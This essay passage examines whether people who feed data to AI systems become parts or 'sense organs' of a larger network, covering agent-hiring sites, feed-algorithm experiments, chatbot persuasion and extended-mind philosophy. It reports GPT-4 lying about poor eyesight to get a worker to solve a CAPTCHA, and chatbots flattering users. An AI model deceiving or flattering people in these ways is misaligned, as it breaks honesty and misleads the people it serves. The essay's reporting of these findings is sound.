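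The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no number of completed jobs, and a profile shows only that a person or program filled in a form. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) describes an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, in which a researcher downloaded the site's data in February and found no bookings and more than 400,000 duplicates among the 500,000 profiles. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and ends its article with an advertisement for them, so its account deserves some caution.

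Reece Rogers of *WIRED* offered his services to AI agents for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. Every task he found was advertising for an AI start-up. One agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours, trying to recruit him for a flower delivery.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) gives early market figures, and *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counts the tasks on offer more carefully. Its count covers every listing its searches found on 31 May, except those that didn't ask anyone to do anything.

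| Date in 2026 | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 539,000 | Workers the site advertised |
| 20 February | 12,049 | Listings the site advertised in total |
| 20 February | 303 | Active listings |
| 31 May | 779 | Task listings in YeckehZaare's audit, of which customers or the site had already cancelled 404 |
| 3 December | 787,000 | Profiles the site advertised |

These figures don't measure finished work, but some people have completed jobs. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes two of them. One person earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying an AI had hired them, though the customer was a human artist who wanted to try out the site. Another earned €9 for a job in Porto, listed without a reason, that involved walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it.

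The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. YeckehZaare's data support this, since the site labelled 676 of the 779 listings as coming from people and 72 as coming from agents or bots. Those 72 listings used only 20 account names. Outsiders can't verify the labels, so people posing as agents may have posted some of the 72.

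Of the listings, 37.1% required photographs and 26.6% required video. YeckehZaare didn't separate listings in which the photograph was the job from those in which it only proved that someone had done the job, so the figures don't show how many customers wanted someone to observe something for them. The person with the sign in Budapest, for example, was performing a task rather than gathering information, and a photograph of the sign would only prove that the task was done.

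One early listing was closer to sensing. An account that presented itself as a collective of AIs offered $5 for photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing", according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. The worker was selling the picture itself and had to decide what was worth photographing.

Schneider gives an older example of an AI hiring a person to see for it. In a safety test, GPT-4 got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. A human tester helped the model use the hiring site. The test shows that a model could use a person's eyesight, but not that it would have sought that help unprompted.

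If an agent paid the commuter $5 to check the underpass, she would be a live sensor in a fairly full sense. The agent's order would determine where she went and what she looked for, and her answer would affect what the agent did next. She would also be interpreting what she saw, since "too deep for a bicycle" is a judgement. The technology for such errands exists, but there is very little evidence that agents order many of them.

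### Workers who demonstrate

Robots have to learn movements that people rarely describe in words. In November 2025, the *Los Angeles Times* described a worker in Karur, in southern India, who straps a camera to his forehead and folds hand towels for the data company Objectways. He follows a fixed sequence of steps and has to start again if he misses one or takes more than a minute. Developers can use such videos to train robots.

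*Egocentric-10K*, a much larger dataset that appeared the same month, contains 10,000 hours of video from 2,153 factory workers, or about four and a half hours each. In April 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the company Micro1 had hired thousands of people in more than 50 countries to film themselves doing chores. One of them, a medical student in Nigeria, earned $15 an hour with a phone strapped to his head. RentAHuman's investor Y Combinator says the platform's current uses include collecting data for AI and robotics companies and an experiment in which an AI manages a laundromat.

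A worker who folds towels with a camera on his forehead is demonstrating a skill to an AI system, although he may seem to be its eye. The camera observes him for the system. His employer already knows what is on the table, and the buyer of the footage mainly wants to see how his hands move.

Office workers can play the same role without a camera. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta was installing software on its American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. The company wanted to use the recordings to train AI agents to do office work. An employee who opens a menu and picks the third item shows an agent how people use a program, even if she reports nothing about the outside world.

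Pay and consent work differently in these cases. The towel folder and the student in Nigeria took jobs whose purpose was to make recordings. Meta pays its employees for other work and records them as they use their work computers. An employee who depends on her salary can't refuse as easily as a player can ignore a landmark. Cameras in people's homes may also film relatives who haven't consented and don't get a share of the pay.

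The man who folds towels is a d-node in data collection, because rejected films change how he folds the next towel. An employee whose computer only records her is a u-node in that recording system, though she may be a d-node in other systems on the same machine.

### Live use and training use

When developers train a model, they adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The finished model then runs without the people who supplied the examples. A chatbot can imitate Jane Austen, who died in 1817, because it learned from her novels, but nobody would consider her part of the running system. Likewise, a person who folds towels to train a robot is not part of the system once the robot has learned the task.

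Live use differs from training use in how soon a system would get worse if people stopped contributing. The traffic map of Leeds would be out of date within minutes if every phone there stopped sending its position, but the delivery robots would navigate just as well tomorrow if every Pokémon Go player stopped scanning tonight.

| Case | What the person mainly does | What does the sensing | Kind of node | Use of the data |
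|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toretter | Feels shaking, identifies it and reports it | The person | U-node, or d-node with email alerts | Live |
| Android alerts | Transports a phone | The accelerometer | D-node when alerts reach her | Live |
| Pokémon Go scans | Aims a camera | The phone's camera | D-node in the game while playing | Building and training models |
| Errands for agents | Acts, and sometimes looks and reports | The person, a camera or both | D-node | Mostly live |
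| Worn cameras | Demonstrates a skill | The camera | D-node while someone checks the films | Training |
| Recorded office work | Demonstrates a skill | The recording software | U-node for the recorder | Training |

People do the sensing themselves only in Toretter and in some of the errands. Toretter was a research system with a few thousand contributors a month, and the errand market has few confirmed jobs. In the Android network, the only very large live system among these examples, people carry the phones that detect the event. Calling all these people "human sensors" would hide whether a person or a device did the sensing.

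The same data can serve both purposes. Readings from an earthquake trigger an alert within seconds, and engineers can study them later to improve the next estimate. If the commuter tells a chatbot that its answer was wrong, the chatbot can use her correction in its next reply, and the company may also keep the conversation for training. She is a live contributor to that reply, but not to a later model's answers to other people.

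Training data also go out of date, which can create a slower kind of dependence on people. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a city's landmarks change each year. After five years, about 59% (0.9⁵) of the original landmarks would still match the model. The robots would then need new images, and their makers might depend on players for a steady supply. However, the makers wouldn't depend on any particular player, and the robots' own cameras could supply many of the images.

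Prompts are the strongest case for people as a large, live source of input, because everyone who uses a chatbot has to tell it something before it can help. But much of what people type is about their own problems, and its immediate use is to answer them. A patient who describes a pain to her doctor also supplies input, but she isn't the doctor's sense organ. A chatbot user is in a different position if the company uses her message to inform other people or to pursue its own aims. If a commuter mentioned a flooded underpass while asking for directions, and the chatbot's maker passed her remark to a flood map, she would have become a sensor for the map.

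## How AI systems influence the people connected to them

A video service records what the commuter watches, predicts what she is likely to click on next, and selects a few videos to show her from the many available. Her response then changes the next prediction. She is a d-node because the service influences what she sees as well as recording what she does.

### A feed that follows her clicks

Suppose the commuter clicks on 20% of the angry posts in her feed and 10% of the calm ones, and every night the service sets the next day's mix to match that day's clicks. On Monday she sees 20 angry posts and 80 calm ones. She clicks on four angry posts and eight calm ones, so on Tuesday angry posts make up a third of her feed.

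Because she is twice as likely to click on an angry post, the ratio of angry posts to calm ones doubles every night:

ratio after *n* nights = ¼ × 2ⁿ

| Day | Angry posts to calm posts | Angry share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Tuesday | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Wednesday | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Thursday | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Friday | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Her taste is the same on Friday as it was on Monday. If she now started clicking on angry and calm posts at the same rate, 80% of her clicks would still land on angry posts and the mix would stay the same. To reduce the share of angry posts, she would have to click on calm posts at a higher rate than angry ones.

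Real feeds use many more signals and keep adding new subjects, so they rarely drift this smoothly. But the example separates two effects that are easy to confuse. The service has changed what the commuter sees, but it has not yet changed her opinions, moods or habits.

### Emotional learning and the Facebook experiments

Schneider believes that social media feeds change people. She argues that platforms such as TikTok and Facebook show as much emotional material as possible because it makes people stay longer and come back sooner. In her account, a rapid stream of upsetting posts favours the brain networks that learn through emotion and association over those that deliberate. What people learn this way is vivid and lasting. It strengthens their existing beliefs, makes alarming events seem more common than they are, and encourages hostility towards outsiders. She adds that users rarely, if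 ever, see evidence against their beliefs.

The memory research she cites supports part of this, since people remember upsetting things well. It doesn't show how much a feed changes anyone's opinions.

Her claim about contrary evidence is too strong, at least for Facebook. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, analysed what all active adult users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. News made up less than 7% of what the median user saw. These figures show that few people saw only like-minded sources on Facebook, but they don't show how often people met a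 counterargument, because a post from someone with opposing politics may not be about politics.

For three months around that year's presidential election, Nyhan and colleagues moved like-minded content down some users' feeds, reducing its share to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. These users saw less uncivil language, but there was no detectable change in any of eight measures of political attitudes, including extremity and belief in false claims. They also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, so their own preferences partly offset the change to their feeds.

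Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, changed more of the feed in the same election by showing some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of the platforms' selection. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and their political attitudes hardly changed. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a George Washington University institute.

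Both experiments belonged to a joint project with Meta, which owns the two platforms. Meta had no power to block the results, so there is little reason to suspect it of hiding unfavorable ones. The main limitation is that the users had already spent years with the algorithm. If it had already shaped their opinions, three months without it might not undo the change.

### Experiments on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, avoided this problem by testing the effects of turning the algorithm both on and off. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers paid American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

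Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current news. A standard deviation measures how far people's answers typically fall from the average. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

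The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Users who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and anyone who follows an account also sees its posts in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues calculate that these users' chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than if they had never switched. The commuter's feed on Friday has the same problem, because the mix persists after its cause has gone.

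This is the best evidence that a feed can have a lasting effect on people, but part of it is indirect, because nobody in the experiment switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and back. The people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, may also differ from the rest in ways the surveys didn't capture, such as a stronger wish for control. The opinion changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

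The algorithm also raised people's use of X by 0.14 standard deviations on a combined measure. This result matters as much to the sense-organ question as the political ones, because people who use X more leave more traces of their behaviour and so give the platform more input.

The study closest to Schneider's claim about emotion is *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used a language model to score political posts on X for eight features, such as support for political violence and distrust of the other party. For a week, a browser extension moved the most hostile posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a new title.

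In a survey after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. While people were reading their feeds, anger and sadness also rose with more hostile posts and fell with fewer, by about four or five points out of 100, but these effects were not significant in the later survey. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

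So hostile posts can make people more hostile without their noticing, as Schneider suspects. Her profit explanation has less support. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, and removing the hostile posts didn't measurably reduce how much people used X. But political posts did get more engagement than posts on other subjects, so an algorithm that rewards engagement probably still spreads some hostility.

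Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test of five alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. One feed favoured compassionate or curious posts, and another added news from credible sources. On average, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two main American parties. All five experiments measured this kind of hostility, so their results can be compared.

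| Experiment | Participants | Length of the change | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 on each platform | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
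| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | 6 months | Gap between feelings for the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Stray and colleagues found a change of only 0.027 standard deviations on their overall index, while Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more. A feed could have a real effect too small for the earlier experiment to detect.

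Even 0.12 is a small shift. If opinions followed a bell curve, the curves for people with and without the algorithm would overlap by about 95%. But small effects add up across a large population. In 2010, Facebook showed 61 million Americans a message encouraging them to vote. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, it directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, or one for every thousand who saw it, and another 280,000 voted because their friends had seen it. Most of the effect therefore passed between close friends, who probably also knew each other offline.

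### Chatbots that persuade

A chatbot can adapt to a person more closely than a feed can, because it can respond to each objection as it comes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such conversations change people's opinions. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

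Ordinary people shifted their partners' views by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Coaching raised the debaters' score to 9.7 points, but that improvement could have been due to chance.

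The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This mechanism differs from the one Schneider describes, because the AI gave people arguments and factual claims to think about. But in an earlier study, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and others found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

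The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This matters for the claim that people would mainly supply a superintelligence with input. A system that persuades someone to give money or vote gets her to act on the world, so her role is closer to that of a hand than a sense organ.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions straight after the conversation, so their results show a large immediate effect. A 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand provides better evidence of lasting change. Participants talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. The AI had given them evidence against something false, so lasting influence isn't always harmful.

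### Bias, flattery and borrowed words

AI systems can also influence people even when they aren't designed to persuade. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. The first participants chose "sad" about 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and chose "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants chose "sad" about 50% of the time at first, and about 56% after seeing the AI's answers.

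Bias grew much less when people learned from other people. Participants were often unaware of how strongly the AI had influenced them. The experiments show a complete loop from people to a machine and back. However, they only measured changes during the experiments, and real users may get corrections from elsewhere.

Flattery may create a slower loop. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to rate agreement highly. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that flattering answers are common in leading chatbots. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, they also found that such answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, but more trusting of the chatbot and more dependent on it. If that trust leads to more good ratings, the next model will learn to flatter too.

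People may also be picking up chatbots' vocabulary. In 2024, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reported that speakers in academic YouTube videos used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot wrote. In 2025, Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek studied unscripted talk in science and technology podcasts, where this is less likely, and also found a rise in many such words.

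These changes continued for many months, longer than most of the feed experiments lasted. The evidence about their cause is weaker, because nobody randomly assigned speakers to use ChatGPT. Some of the words might have become fashionable anyway, and people also learn words from one another.

### Dissolvence or ordinary influence?

Dissolvence, the loss of freedom that comes with being part of a larger whole, would be a much deeper change than borrowing a few words. Schneider cites a 2000 paper on it by Bernard Testa and Lemont Kier, who worked in medicinal chemistry. As the whole gains new properties, its parts lose some of the states that were open to them. For example, it takes six numbers to give the positions of two loose atoms, three for each. If a rigid bond fixes the distance between them, five are enough.

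Schneider describes the loss as a reduction in the number of probable states, which the whole system trades for more efficient information processing. Evidence of dissolvence among people would therefore have to show that belonging to the network had made their behaviour less varied, and that the network had gained something from this.

A map service can make drivers less independent, though less so than cells in a body. If three drivers each choose independently between a bridge and an underpass, there are eight possible combinations. If they all follow a map service that sends exactly one of them through the underpass, traffic flows better and only three combinations remain. Assuming the combinations are equally likely in each case, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to about 1.6. The other five combinations are now improbable but still possible, because any driver can ignore the app, whereas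 a liver cell can't leave the body and live alone.

The feed experiments mostly measure changes in average opinion, which can shift without people's views becoming any less varied. Human debaters also shifted people's opinions, by more than feeds did in some experiments, and we would normally call that persuasion.

There is evidence of lost variety, and the shared vocabulary is a mild example. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some writers use story ideas from an AI. Readers rated these stories as more creative on average than those of writers who worked alone, but the stories were also more similar to one another. This is only half of dissolvence, because the writers' choices narrowed but no larger system became better at anything as a result. For now, the evidence supports the view that AI systems influence people in ordinary ways on a very large scale, and somewhat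 narrow what they say and write.

### Whether people lose agency

Schneider fears that chatbots will slowly harm people in ways beyond changing their opinions. She expects people to hand over more of their thinking to chatbots, practise their own analytical and creative skills less, and prefer artificial companions to human ones. A personalised chatbot would also have information about its user's weaknesses. Children who grow up with such chatbots may have nothing to compare them with.

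An experiment that lasts a few weeks or months can't show whether this will happen, because much depends on whether small effects build up or fade. If a feed pushed people's opinions 0.03 standard deviations in one direction every six months and none of the effect faded, their opinions would move 0.6 standard deviations in ten years, a large change. If half of the accumulated effect faded every six months, the total would never exceed 0.06. Stray and colleagues suspect that their participants had finished adjusting to the new feeds by the end of the study. If they are right, at least that kind of effect levels off.

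AI may affect people's skills differently from their opinions. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations at four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. The decline is still closer to Schneider's worry than a shift in political opinion is, because the doctors seem to have become worse at a job they used to do without help.

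However, people can also steer their feeds by choosing whom to follow, and about a quarter of the people in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had already turned the algorithm off. Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues showed that outsiders can rearrange a platform's feed without the platform's cooperation. A less divisive feed doesn't necessarily drive users away. In the test by Stray and colleagues, time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose slightly on X.

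People can also leave a service. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes an experiment in which people deactivated their accounts during France's 2022 presidential election. Together with earlier studies, it suggests that leaving improves well-being slightly, by about 0.05 standard deviations. People who leave also know less about the news. Leaving is harder when an employer or a whole group of friends uses the service.

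Governments can change the rules for all users. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their feeds that doesn't depend on profiling the user.

All these forms of control work better when people notice the influence, and many participants in these experiments didn't. Turning an algorithm off may not end its influence. If it has already led the commuter to follow fifty new accounts, she will keep seeing their posts until she unfollows them.

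## When a connected person counts as part of the network

The commuter and her dog influence each other. He gets her out of bed, she decides where they walk, and they have trained each other, but neither is part of the other. The same could be true of people and the feeds and chatbots that influence them.

The word "part" also has a loose sense and a demanding one. In the loose sense, a part of a part is also part of the whole, so if the commuter is part of a network, her liver is too. In the demanding sense, a part must contribute to what the whole does, so a violinist is part of an orchestra but her liver isn't. People can be a network's sense organs only if they are parts of it in the demanding sense, because a sense organ does a job for the body it belongs to.

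Philosophers have mostly asked whether devices can become part of a person's mind, while Schneider concludes that people become part of a system made largely of devices. An argument for one claim doesn't automatically support the other, since two different things can't be parts of each other.

### Nerves, muscles and pencils

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, describe a mistake they call the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. Two things are coupled if they affect each other in some regular way. The fallacy is to conclude that one is therefore part of the other. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract aren't part of the muscle. Likewise, a pencil doesn't start to think when a mathematician does sums with it.

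Adams and Aizawa think that whether something belongs to a thinking system depends on its own nature, so we need a "mark of the cognitive" that separates thinking from other processes. They propose two conditions. Thinking must involve *nonderived content*, which means that at least some of its states don't get their meaning from convention. A red light means "stop" because people agreed that it should, but a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. Thinking must also consist of particular kinds of causal process, such as those behind the regularities that psychologists find in human memory. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no settled theory of what counts as cognitive.

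Their objection applies differently to people than to pencils, because the commuter's brain meets both conditions and she is clearly the right kind of thing to be part of a thinking system. The network's status is doubtful, because the symbols on its servers may get their meaning only from the people who build and use it. If so, the network is to her what the pencil is to the mathematician.

Schneider could also use the muscle example in her defense. The nerve cells aren't part of the muscle, but both are parts of the body. Similarly, the commuter and her map service could both be parts of a global brain even if she isn't part of the service. That depends on whether there is a larger whole with anything like the unity of a body.

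### Otto's notebook

Adams and Aizawa were attacking an idea from *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in the notebook where he writes down everything important. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If she believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, he believed it before he opened the notebook. They conclude that part of Otto's mind is outside his head.

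Clark and Chalmers make a similar argument about the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers say that if a brain implant did the turning, we would call it thinking, so we should also call it thinking when the player uses the button. Adams and Aizawa reply that the shapes on the screen are the blocks themselves, not representations of them.

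Not every useful object qualifies. Otto's notebook has four relevant features:

- He rarely acts without it when its information would be useful.
- He can get the information easily.
- He accepts what it says automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers were less sure that the last feature is necessary. In 1998, they thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions, except for someone unusually dependent on computers and trusting of them. Many more people would now come close to fitting that exception.

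Clark replies that Adams and Aizawa ask the wrong question, because a part of a thinking system needn't think by itself. A single nerve cell in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't recognise a spiral, but it is part of a monkey that does. The notebook needn't think by itself either. Clark would ask instead what kind of coupling makes something part of a thinking system rather than a tool that the system uses. He adds that even a part of the right nature could belong to one system, another or none, and it is hard to see what except coupling would determine which. This matters especially for people, because the commuter's brain has the right nature to be part of any number of thinking systems.

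Piredda (2017) also defends the extended mind against these criticisms in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but set a stricter condition. They hold that thinking spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means or says. Suppose the commuter wrongly reports that the underpass is clear, and the map service sends drivers into the water. If the company blocks her account and blames a bad source, it treats her as an outsider.

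Otto's notebook counts as part of Otto because of how he relies on it, so by the same reasoning the commuter would count as part of the network only if the network relied on her in that way. Clark and Chalmers allow that a person can play the notebook's role. One partner in a very close couple might serve as the other's memory, and a waiter might store a regular customer's belief about her favourite dishes.

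The commuter doesn't play that role for her map service, which works just as well when she stays home. Networks also seldom rely on one person's report without confirmation. The earthquake detector Toretter waited for several posts, and many customers on RentAHuman ask for proof.

### Diva's implant

The case for counting a device as part of the mind is stronger for one inside the skull than for a notebook. In a 2009 review of Clark's book on the extended mind, the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked sarcastically whether his robot vacuum cleaner was part of his mind. *The extended mind thesis* recounts that Clark replied by describing a spiny lobster whose rhythmic chewing returned after researchers replaced a damaged nerve cell with a silicon circuit.

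Clark then imagined a human case in his letter to the London Review of Books. A woman called Diva loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage, and a silicon circuit restores it. Her brain and the circuit now do division together, so part of a mental process isn't biological.

Schneider agrees. A circuit that works as closely with the brain as the brain's regions work with one another avoids two objections to the notebook case. Critics say that the notebook's link to the brain is too thin and that most people manage without their notebooks. The circuit does not have to be inside the head, either. Schneider mentions an artificial hippocampus, an experimental device for restoring memory, whose processor was outside the body as far as she knew. But in *Cyborg Divas and Hybrid Minds*, she and Joseph Corabi are pessimistic about the mind-extension technologies available at the time.

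However, the circuit becomes part of Diva without making her part of anything else. Suppose the circuit is a program on a company's server, and the same server also plans train timetables. The server is then part of both Diva's mind and the company's network, so the two overlap, but neither contains the other. Diva would be part of the network only if she also did something for it. For example, the company might send difficult photographs to her visual cortex and use her brain's response to sort them.

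### Whether Schneider escapes the objection

Schneider says that her argument doesn't depend on extended cognition. Even if the critics are right that the link between a person and her laptop is too weak to extend her mind, the person can exchange feedback with a global brain and it can manipulate her, so she is still a d-node. Schneider herself doubts that using a laptop extends anyone's mind.

This answers only the narrow objection, about what belongs to a person's mind. The general objection is that coupling doesn't make one thing part of another, whether or not a mind is involved. Adding feedback doesn't answer that objection, because muscles contain sensors that send signals back to the nervous system, yet the nerve cells that drive a muscle aren't part of the muscle. The fourth premise doesn't answer it either, because that premise is nearly true by definition.

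Schneider could reply that she means "part" in the sense that a baker is part of an economy, which doesn't require the baker's mind to extend into the bank. This reply works, but it makes her conclusion modest, since everyone who buys bread is also part of an economy. It also fits poorly with her description elsewhere of the d-node as part of a "larger distributed cognitive system", because an economy isn't obviously a cognitive system. If the global brain is one, its members need a closer tie to it than customers have to a market. There are several ways to test for such a tie.

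### Strong links inside, weak links across the edge

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, called a system *nearly decomposable* in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity* if it consists of groups whose members interact strongly with one another and weakly with members of other groups.

His example was a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose that temperature differences halve every ten minutes between cubicles in the same room, and every ten hours between rooms. After an hour, about 1.6% of a difference between cubicles is left, compared with 93% of a difference between rooms. Each room can therefore be studied alone in the short run, although in the long run rooms affect one another, mainly through their average temperatures.

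By this standard, the edge of a system is where interaction becomes weak. The commuter can be part of a larger system even though her brain cells interact with one another far more than with her phone, just as a cubicle with its own partitions is still part of a room. Whether she is part of the network depends on how strong her links to it are compared with her links to everything else.

Suppose, on an invented scale, that a connected person's links to the network have a strength of 3, and her links to her family, her colleagues and the street outside have a strength of 10. Drawing the network's boundary to leave her out cuts links with a strength of 3, and drawing it to include her cuts links with a strength of 10, so the cleaner boundary leaves her out. If an implant raised the strength of her links to the network to 30, the cleaner boundary would include her.

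The result changes if her family and colleagues are connected too. A boundary around the network and all of them might cut very few links. But the system inside that boundary would be human society with its machines, which is closer to Heylighen's global brain than to Schneider's.

The strength of a link also has no agreed unit. An hour of video contains far more data than a text message about a sick child, but the message may change the commuter's day much more. Whether she counts as part of the network also depends on the time scale. She thinks independently of it from one second to the next, but over several years the two may shape each other considerably.

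### Markov blankets

Another test uses probability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term *Markov blanket* in 1988 for a set of variables that separates some variables from the rest. Once we know the state of the blanket, the state of either side tells us nothing more about the other. If μ is what is inside, η is what is outside and *b* is the blanket, then

p(μ, η | *b*) = p(μ | *b*) × p(η | *b*)

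The vertical line means "given". Suppose a map service learns about the underpass only from the commuter's messages. When she writes that it is flooded, it is flooded 90% of the time, and the service closes the road on its map 80% of the time. Because the service has no other information, the probability of both, given her message, is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the service also had a camera there, it would close the road more often when the flood was real, and multiplying the two probabilities would give the wrong answer. The blanket would then have to include the camera's signal.

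The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses such blankets to describe the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings. He divides a blanket's states into two kinds. *Sensory states* respond to what is outside and affect what is inside, but what is inside doesn't affect them directly. *Active states* respond to what is inside and affect what is outside, but what is outside doesn't affect them directly. Active states can affect sensory ones, as when the muscles around an eye move it and change what reaches the retina.

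This tool gives several answers to the sense-organ question, depending on where we put the boundary. If we treat incoming messages as the sensory states and the service's directions as the active ones, the commuter is outside, along with the flood. We can also put the boundary further out and treat the commuter herself as a sensory state, provided that the service influences her only through the directions it sends. She is then part of the boundary, much like an eye. With a two-way implant, we could put the boundary at her eyes and ears and count her brain as inside.

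Memory causes another problem. The commuter remembers the message she sent yesterday, and the server has stored it, so her memory matches the server's contents in a way that today's messages can't explain. To separate the two, the blanket has to include a record of past messages as well as the present ones.

Critics argue that this flexibility makes blankets unsuitable for finding real boundaries. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), distinguish Pearl's blankets, which are features of a statistical model, from Friston's, which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. They argue that the mathematics alone doesn't show that a blanket in a model is a boundary in the world. Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai had already shown in 2021 that different published definitions of the blanket weren't equivalent. A Markov blanket can help state precisely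 the commuter's place in the network, but someone has to choose the variables first, and the answer depends largely on that choice.

### Groups that think

If a group has mental abilities of its own, its members have a good claim to be parts of a thinking system. Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone defended the possibility of such abilities in *Recognizing Group Cognition* (2010). They used the philosopher William Wimsatt's test of whether a property of a whole depends on how its parts are organised. A pile of bricks weighs the same if we swap or rearrange the bricks, whereas a radio stops working if we rearrange its components.

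Experiments on group memory suggest that some groups work well partly because of which people are in them. In 1995, Diane Wei Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote taught people to assemble radios, either alone or in the groups they would later work in. Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes. Their members had learned who knew what, so each could leave some details to someone else. When Moreland and colleagues later trained people in groups and then moved them into new ones, most of the advantage disappeared.

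Other drivers' phones can easily replace a commuter's contribution to a traffic map. A person would be harder to replace if they had worked with the same AI agents for years and the agents had learned to use their strengths.

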